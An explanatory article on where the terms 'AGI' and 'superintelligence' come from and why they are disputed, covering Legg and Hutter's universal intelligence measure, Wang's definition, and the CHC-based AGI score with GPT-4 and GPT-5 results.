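# What "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" mean, and why the terms are disputed

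## Where do the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad abilities at about human level or above. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, which some writers call artificial superintelligence (ASI). The largest AI companies name one or both as their goal, and since September 2026 "superintelligence" has also been the US government's official name for AI. Neither term has an agreed definition. People disagree about how broad a machine's abilities must be, how good it must be at each task, and what measurement would show that it qualifies.

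GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is AGI under some definitions but not others. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two weeks later George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), asked several researchers what the term meant to them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google answered that machines became general once they had mastered language. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the models of that time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, a standard Astra easily meets. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, wants a system that is more compact than a person and has read far less, yet learns and reasons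 better. Astra doesn't qualify under his definition because it learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The foundation ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, was more cautious. It defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported that Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on nearly every level of the foundation's newest puzzles. It still declined to call the model AGI, but did not rule out that it was.

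### From "artificial intelligence" to "AGI"

The ambition is older than either term. In August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". Their conjecture was that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, and nothing in it limited the field to single tasks. Not everyone liked the name. At the workshop itself, in 1956, some participants preferred "complex information processing", the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

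Within a decade, the British mathematician I. J. Good was writing about machines that would exceed human intelligence. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* was published in 1965, and jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, dates the writing to 1964. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition demands much more than matching an ordinary person, and it is close to what researchers now mean by superintelligence.

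The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. The paper is mainly about an arms race between countries whose self-copying factories could assemble weapons molecule by molecule. Late in the paper, Gubrud argued that advanced AI could start the same race without nanotechnology. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that at least equals the human brain in complexity and speed. Such a system can also pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and people can use it in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind.

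Gubrud's definition combines several standards that later writers separated. Complexity and speed describe the machinery, reasoning with general knowledge is a mental ability, and usefulness in industry or war depends on which jobs the machine can take over. Gubrud cared most about the jobs. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle, and he added that the systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain. He also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. A computer that reasoned like a person would not get tired, and its owners could copy it rather than spend 20 years educating another. He thought real systems would develop in unexpected forms that bypassed human equivalence. If he is right, there may never be a point at which a machine matches a person in every ability, which makes "human level" an awkward threshold.

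The people who made the term popular do not seem to have got it from Gubrud. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at and beyond the human level. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's 1997 paper only some years later.

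Popular accounts therefore credit different people, and each has some basis. As far as anyone has found, Gubrud used the phrase first. Legg apparently arrived at it independently, and Goertzel spread it. Goertzel has also said that Peter Voss, another researcher in the same email discussion, may have suggested the phrase. He dates the book to 2005, but its copyright year is 2007. The survey of definitions in *AGI*, by the AI evaluation group METR, dates Gubrud's paper to November 1997, and that date is secure.

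According to Mitchell, the field needed a new name for its original goal because AI had narrowed its focus. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and some researchers felt that colleagues who built systems for single games had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who even mentioned building a machine that could really think got a reputation as "a nutcase".

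Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that the new label was "a pejorative" because it sorted researchers into those who pursued the real goal and those who supposedly wasted their time on small ones. Her objection has held up well, because some work on games and other limited problems later helped advance machine intelligence more broadly.

The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil already used. Goertzel objected that it implied other programs were "weak", which seemed the wrong word for one that had just beaten Kasparov at chess. Philosophers also already used the phrase for a different question, whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" appealed partly because it echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that "AGI" was flawed too,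 writing that no real system will ever be completely general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The current use of "superintelligence" developed separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1997 and published it in 1998, at about the same time as Gubrud's paper. He used the word to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it widely known. The AGI researchers around Goertzel expected machines to progress from AGI to superintelligence because, as Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

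### Generality and performance

A narrow AI system, such as a program that translates text or predicts the shapes of proteins, may excel at one kind of task but cannot transfer that ability to others. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, contrasts AGI with such systems and defines it as AI whose competence transfers to tasks for which nobody specifically trained it.

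This contrast concerns generality, which is how many kinds of task a system can do. Performance, which is how well it does each task, is a separate scale. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any human but can do almost nothing else, so its performance is superhuman and its generality is close to zero. The first large language models were far more general, though they wrote clumsily and made constant mistakes. They could attempt a recipe, a poem or a summary of a contract.

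Much confusion comes from mistaking high performance for generality. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes Deep Blue and the protein-folding system AlphaFold as a narrow version of superhuman intelligence. That description is reasonable, but neither system is superintelligent in Good's or Bostrom's sense, which requires both very high performance and very high generality. Similarly, improving a program's chess play does not by itself bring AGI closer.

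In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined the two scales in a grid. They divided systems into narrow and general ones and rated each kind as "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" or "Superhuman", with a further level for systems that involve no AI. They rated then-current chatbots, including ChatGPT, as "emerging AGI", meaning about equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. On such a grid AGI comes in degrees, so a claim that it has arrived is incomplete unless it specifies the level.

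A system trained only to predict text might still count as general. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, so the human case does not support a general link between language and thought. His claim, as Musser reports it, is limited to language models, in which linguistic and reasoning abilities do not separate cleanly.

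### How a language model learns

A large language model is a system trained to predict the next piece of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next.

Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the system compares each prediction with the token that followed. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. An algorithm calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the model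 further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Once people start to use the model, its weights normally stay fixed. It produces a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one from the longer text. It can still pick up a new task from what the user writes, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives "blickota" as the plural of an invented word "blick" and "daxota" as the plural of "dax", then asks for the plural of "wug", a capable model will answer "wugota" without any change to its weights. In a new conversation that rule is gone, unless the surrounding software has saved it and puts it back into the prompt.

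A system capable of continual learning would acquire new knowledge and skills during use and keep them. IEEE lists this among the abilities that critics most often say models will not gain from size alone. Definitions of AGI differ on whether it requires this ability, which people show when they learn a job and can still do it the next day.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores can mislead because the test questions, or very similar ones, may have been in the training text. Scores on exams written for people can also mislead. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that a lawyer does, but Mitchell warned in Scientific American that a machine with the same score may not be able to.

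### Why people want an operational definition

An operational definition states the measurement and the threshold that decide whether something qualifies. "Fever" is vague until a doctor defines it as a body temperature of 38 °C or more, which anyone with a thermometer can check. Most talk of AGI includes no such definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, followed Brockman in announcing that AGI had arrived with Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

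OpenAI's own wording has the same weakness. Its charter refers to economically valuable work, and elsewhere the company has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked in Information Age which humans that meant, at what tasks, and with what tools or memory. Conditions such as memory can change a score greatly. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's puzzles under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another, in which it could keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. An operational definition therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the pass mark.

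The DeepMind grid names the levels but does not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must master to count as general. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the yardstick, divides human cognition into ten domains and adapts psychological tests to each. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage instead listed ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Under either scheme, test results could contradict a claim that a system is general, which is not possible with a definition as vague as "generally smarter than humans".

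A precise definition of AGI matters partly because some governments now refer to AGI in their policies. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of the term's definitions at once. But a definition based on test scores requires someone to choose the tasks and their weights, and a critic can accept every score and still reject those choices. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

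## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically?

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing an intelligence test's tasks and weights by hand. They included every task a computer could set and used a mathematical rule to weight them. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from experts' definitions of human intelligence and reduces them to one idea, which their companion list, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), gives as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The paper then expresses each part of that phrase mathematically.

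### How universal intelligence works

An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, a dog or a person, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each turn, the environment produces an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a trainer can guide an agent by rewarding the right behaviour even if it can't understand a task explained in words, as was true of dogs and most machines of the time.

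In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent guesses each time how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The same format fits a game of chess, an exam or almost any other challenge, because the reward can depend on whatever the tester wants the agent to achieve.

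V measures the agent's success in an environment. It is the agent's total reward, averaged over all the ways the interaction could go by chance. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

Combining these results into one score requires weighting them. There are infinitely many computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate, so they cannot all count equally, because any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. They measure simplicity by K, the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the record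 will reproduce it.

Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves its weight. Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum over all computable environments:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect the next number to be 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The first four numbers don't rule out 58, but an IQ test would mark it wrong. Legg and Hutter's weights likewise favour agents that bet on the simple pattern.

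A toy case with only three environments shows the arithmetic. Real environments would have much larger values of K.

| Environment | K | Weight 2^(−K) | V for agent A | V for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 6 | 0.015625 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A's total is 0.225 + 0.0125 + 0.003125, or about 0.241. Agent B's is 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.0125, or about 0.188. A scores higher even though B does better in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment counts four times as much as the second and sixteen times as much as the third.

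The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on this measure, because chess is complex enough to carry little weight and Deep Blue would score almost nothing on other tasks. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic learning program, which keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, would beat it. That fits the usual view that Deep Blue was narrow. But the same weighting conflicts with judging machines by the jobs they can do. Describing the work of a hospital ward would take an enormously long program, so mastering that work would, by itself, hardly change Υ.

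AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory behind AIXI. The agent starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with weight 2^(−K). As observations and rewards arrive, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them. Before each move, it evaluates every possible future in every environment that is still possible and picks the action with the highest expected reward, a calculation no real computer could complete.

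The scale does not define a "human level". Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, and they suspected that the human score might not be especially high, because much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input. Someone would therefore have to choose a threshold before even a perfect measurement of Υ could show whether a machine was AGI.

### The choice of programming language

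The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another might need thousands. Theorists call the chosen language, or the idealised computer that runs it, the reference machine.

Suppose a different language swaps the complexities of the first two environments in the toy case, so that the first has a K of 4 and the second a K of 2. Agent A's total falls to about 0.109 and agent B's rises to about 0.244, so B now looks more than twice as intelligent as A even though neither agent has changed.

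The choice of language matters in Υ because K is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator program, so switching languages changes K by at most the translator's length. Mathematicians often treat that change as harmless, and for many purposes it is. For example, a thousand-bit translator hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a billion bits.

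Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided that the languages were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum. They also proved that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

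Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the knowledge or structure a learner has before it starts a task, which for AIXI is the set of weights. Leike and Hutter designed a language that gives a large weight to one world. This world behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule, but stops giving rewards forever once the agent breaks it. AIXI then follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that it could break the rule without losing all future reward, because it would have to break the rule to find out. In a task of predicting bits, such a prior could keep AIXI following a rule that gets one bit in three right, when tossing a coin would get half.

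Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes it. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines mathematically, by how easily they simulate one another, but the probability distribution his method needed turned out not to exist. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard language, but people could still dispute the choice of standard. The requirement may also fail to exclude the bad cases. If AIXI is to obey the rule whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, then by Leike and Hutter's bounds the rigged language needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary language's programs.

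AIXI explores too little to correct its first assumptions, so several researchers have modified it to explore more. Tor Lattimore's version, BayesExp, eventually does as well as possible on average, whatever the language, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one environment at random, according to how likely each seems, and acts for a while as if that one were real. These changes improve the agent but don't alter the measure, Υ, so ranking two agents by it still requires someone to choose a language.

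Some critics reject the weights regardless of the language used to define them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### Computing the score, and the cost of being clever

Even if everyone agreed on a language, nobody could calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. Finding the shortest program for something means running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and there is no general method for identifying them.

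Legg and Hutter replied that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, but they check real sequences for only a limited number of regularities. If passing those checks were the definition, someone could build a patterned sequence that met it. Similarly, a tester could generate a large sample of environments, run the agent in each and weight the results by program length.

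This is a fair defence of the definition, but putting it into practice has been hard. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a test from it was "not straightforward". José Hernández-Orallo had already produced a usable related test, the C-Test, by replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. People who take it continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is "m". However, the C-Test covers only prediction, while an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework also has to act.

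Another objection is that Υ ignores how much computing power and memory an agent needs. An impossibly large table that listed a good action for every situation would score as well as an efficient program that chose the same actions. Legg and Hutter accept this, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency a worthwhile aim, but separate from intelligence.

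Υ accounts for part of the cost of learning, so the related complaint that it ignores this cost is only half right. An agent that learns slowly during the test usually collects less reward, which lowers its V. But V counts only what happens after the test begins, so a system already trained on trillions of tokens gets the same score as one that behaves identically with no training. This is a serious omission for anyone who thinks intelligence means learning from little experience. François Chollet's 2019 measure takes prior knowledge and experience into account.

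### Wang's alternative: adaptation under limits

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that "insufficient" is a technical term here, meaning that the system is finite, is open and works in real time. A finite system cannot store or process everything, an open system may meet problems that nobody prepared it for, and a system working in real time has limited time to reach an answer.

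An ordinary sorting program is not intelligent in Wang's sense, however well it sorts, because it treats the same list the same way every time. Wang writes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that in the human mind, the solution to the same problem often changes with experience. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, arguably does not qualify either, because it has unlimited computing power and never has to ration it.

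Legg and Hutter had considered an earlier version of Wang's definition and called such limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that the condition adds nothing if every real system has limited resources, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Their second point is stronger than their first, because not every system copes with its limits by adapting, so Wang's condition does separate some machines from others.

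Wang's one-line definition contains no unit of measurement and no pass mark, but it does change what would count as evidence of intelligence. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a machine would have to acquire and transfer skills under new conditions with little preparation, and solving many tasks would not be enough. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, argues that success at tasks should count for slightly more than he allows, as it does when people judge animals or human experts.

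Wang's definition also rules out a superintelligence beyond human comprehension. If intelligence is a set of principles that people understand well enough to build into a machine, the machine may solve more problems than its builders can, but it will use the same principles.

Wang chose his definition using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research and simplicity. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applied the same criteria but preferred to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Wang had acknowledged that researchers weigh the criteria differently, so the choice of definition also depends on the weights they use.

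Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University sides with Wang. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of such definitions, Bennett objects that Legg and Hutter assign intelligence to software alone, when a program's success also depends on the hardware or body that turns its output into behaviour, and on its surroundings, including the people who judge the result. Bennett calls the idea of a free-standing software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's division between mind and body. On this view, the reference machine is a problem because complexity depends on the body that interprets the information.

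Bennett instead treats software, body and environment as one system. If one system can complete every task that another can, and more, it is more adaptable. An AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who has to plan useful experiments and learn what causes what. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it often gives no answer, because it can't rank two systems if each can do something the other cannot.

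The survey also reports some evidence against favouring simplicity. In experiments with binary arithmetic, programs that chose the least restrictive rule consistent with the requirements generalised 110–500% better than programs that chose the simplest one. Binary arithmetic is a small domain, so this result is more a reason to doubt Occam's razor than a basis for replacing it.

### General compared with what?

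The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, imply that no learning or search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. This seems to rule out general intelligence. For example, suppose an agent sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and guesses the third. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever the first two bits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1, so every fixed rule for guessing is right for exactly four of the eight.

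The result depends on giving all eight sequences the same weight. Legg and Hutter pointed out that their measure does not do this, so the standard theorems do not apply to it. They accepted that some broader theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but they knew of none. The real world also does not resemble an even mixture of all possible worlds, most of which have no pattern to learn. Where there are patterns, one learner can outperform another across a very wide range of tasks.

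The theorems still rule out a generality that favours no kind of problem over any other. They don't determine which problems should count for more, which is also the issue in the reference-machine dispute. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) therefore defines generality only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a resource budget.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". They argue that a system with finite energy that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This is true only if each task needs its own share of energy, but, as they acknowledge, a system can apply what it learns from one task to others with a common structure. A scale can also rank systems even if none can reach its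 maximum.

Others deny that general intelligence exists even in people. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural" and that AGI was little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Gopnik thinks machines face similar trade-offs. If so, no system can be best at everything, though one could still be good at far more things than another.

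Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, made a similar case on a podcast in late 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports him saying that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". His example was chess, at which he said "we suck", because people cannot hold enough possible moves in memory to search them as a computer does.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He compared brains and AI foundation models to Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program. As for chess, he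 found it amazing that people had invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. But a month later, at Davos, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reported.

LeCun also co-authored the paper on specialisation, which answers Hassabis directly. Goldfeder and colleagues write that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". That is true, but most of the remaining problems have no structure that anyone could learn or would want to learn. Hassabis's standard is too lenient. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable if someone wrote the program, but that would not make it able to learn. Neither LeCun's comparison with every possible problem nor Hassabis's question of what people could learn without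 practical limits shows how broadly a real person or machine can learn in a realistic amount of time.

The two sides are closer on that narrower question than their language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues say people have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range of tasks they evolved for. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They count only tasks with "utility", to exclude infinitely many pointless ones, and leave others to decide what "utility" means.

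## Can AGI be defined by comparison with the human mind?

Legg and Hutter's scale has no mark for "human level", so it can't be used to tell when a machine has become as generally intelligent as a person. Other researchers measure machines against people, the only example of general intelligence available to study. They have to choose which people to compare machines with, which abilities to test and how to combine the results.

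Hendrycks and colleagues made the most detailed attempt at such a definition in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. They use "versatility" to mean generality and "proficiency" to mean performance. To make the definition testable, they used a classification of mental abilities from psychology.

### How psychologists mapped human abilities

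The model of the human mind used for this comparison is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that explain people's scores on many tests.

Factor analysis starts with correlations, which are numbers from −1 to 1 that show how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose a few hundred people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and maze-solving. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7, and so do rotation and mazes, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial one at only 0.3. Two factors, one verbal and one spatial, then account for most of the pattern. The calculation finds the clusters, and psychologists name them by what the tests in each have in common.

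The correlation of 0.3 also matters, because it would be close to zero if verbal and spatial ability were unrelated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this. Carroll's 1993 survey of research on these correlations arranged human abilities in three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a path, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the best-supported model of human intelligence. They write that by the 2000s almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person followed it, at least implicitly.

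### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from CHC and gave each a weight of 10%. A system that can do all the tasks for these abilities scores 100% and counts as AGI. The paper describes the tasks but doesn't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can therefore score a system by hand with the best tests available, but two people may reach different totals.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
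|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a card-sorting rule from feedback alone | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
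| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met the day before | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from tests that involve images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process. Another seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics.

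The test leaves out physical skills and the sense of touch because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure only the mind. It also leaves out specialised job skills, so the score does not predict how much work a machine could take over. Their examples are all in English. The standard is more demanding than it sounds, since 100% stands for someone who has mastered every area tested, which a university degree does not guarantee.

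GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two original models on the project's website. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore does not measure how far current models are from AGI.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examined where GPT-5 lost points and concluded that ordinary engineering could close most of the gaps. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% overall by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

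### The zero for memory

Long-term memory storage is the only ability in which both models scored zero. It covers tasks that are easy for people, such as summarizing the ending of a draft novel from the day before or preparing a balance sheet in a format discussed earlier in the week. Four of the ten points are for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. The models failed because their weights stay fixed after training and each session starts afresh.

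Retrieval, a separate ability, concerns what the model learned in training. Both models produced ideas quickly but lost all four points for accuracy because they often made things up. One test question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions that models answer without the internet. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers much less often, which suggests that the problem can be solved.

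Storage looked harder, though developers already had ways around it, such as putting a whole history of documents into the prompt or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. They argue that long prompts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and don't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that real storage might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Khoja and Hiscott thought this would take a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

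A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *a bad definition of agi* that the line between an ability and a workaround is arbitrary. The memory test bars external tools, but GPT-5 could write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which is also a workaround because it uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The critic adds that expense can't be the dividing line, because training a language model is itself an enormously expensive workaround.

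Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, instead count everything the developer ships as part of the machine, including built-in tools, and give people in the comparison group the same tools. They admit that this can spoil a test. If a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. But a private conversation is not on the internet, so a system that saved notes on one and answered correctly about it a month later would have done what the storage tasks require. The zero is therefore a fair description of the bare model but may be a poor one of a product that keeps notes.

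### Weights and averages

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, though they say other weights could be reasonable. Within the abilities, the weights are not equal, and some are hard to defend. For instance, transcribing speech is worth four points, while planning is worth one.

Adjusting the main weights moderately does not change GPT-5's total much. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the weights of the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, the total would fall from 57% to 51%. If speed did not count, the total would rise to 60%.

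The averaging rule matters much more. As fractions, GPT-5's ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their arithmetic mean is 0.57, or 57%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product. Because one score is zero, the product is zero and GPT-5 scores 0%. GPT-4 has four zeros and also scores 0%, so by the geometric mean there was no progress between the two.

With the arithmetic mean, a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it shouldn't, because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs somewhere to store what one has learned. Fourati uses a family of averages that runs from lenient to strict:

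M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

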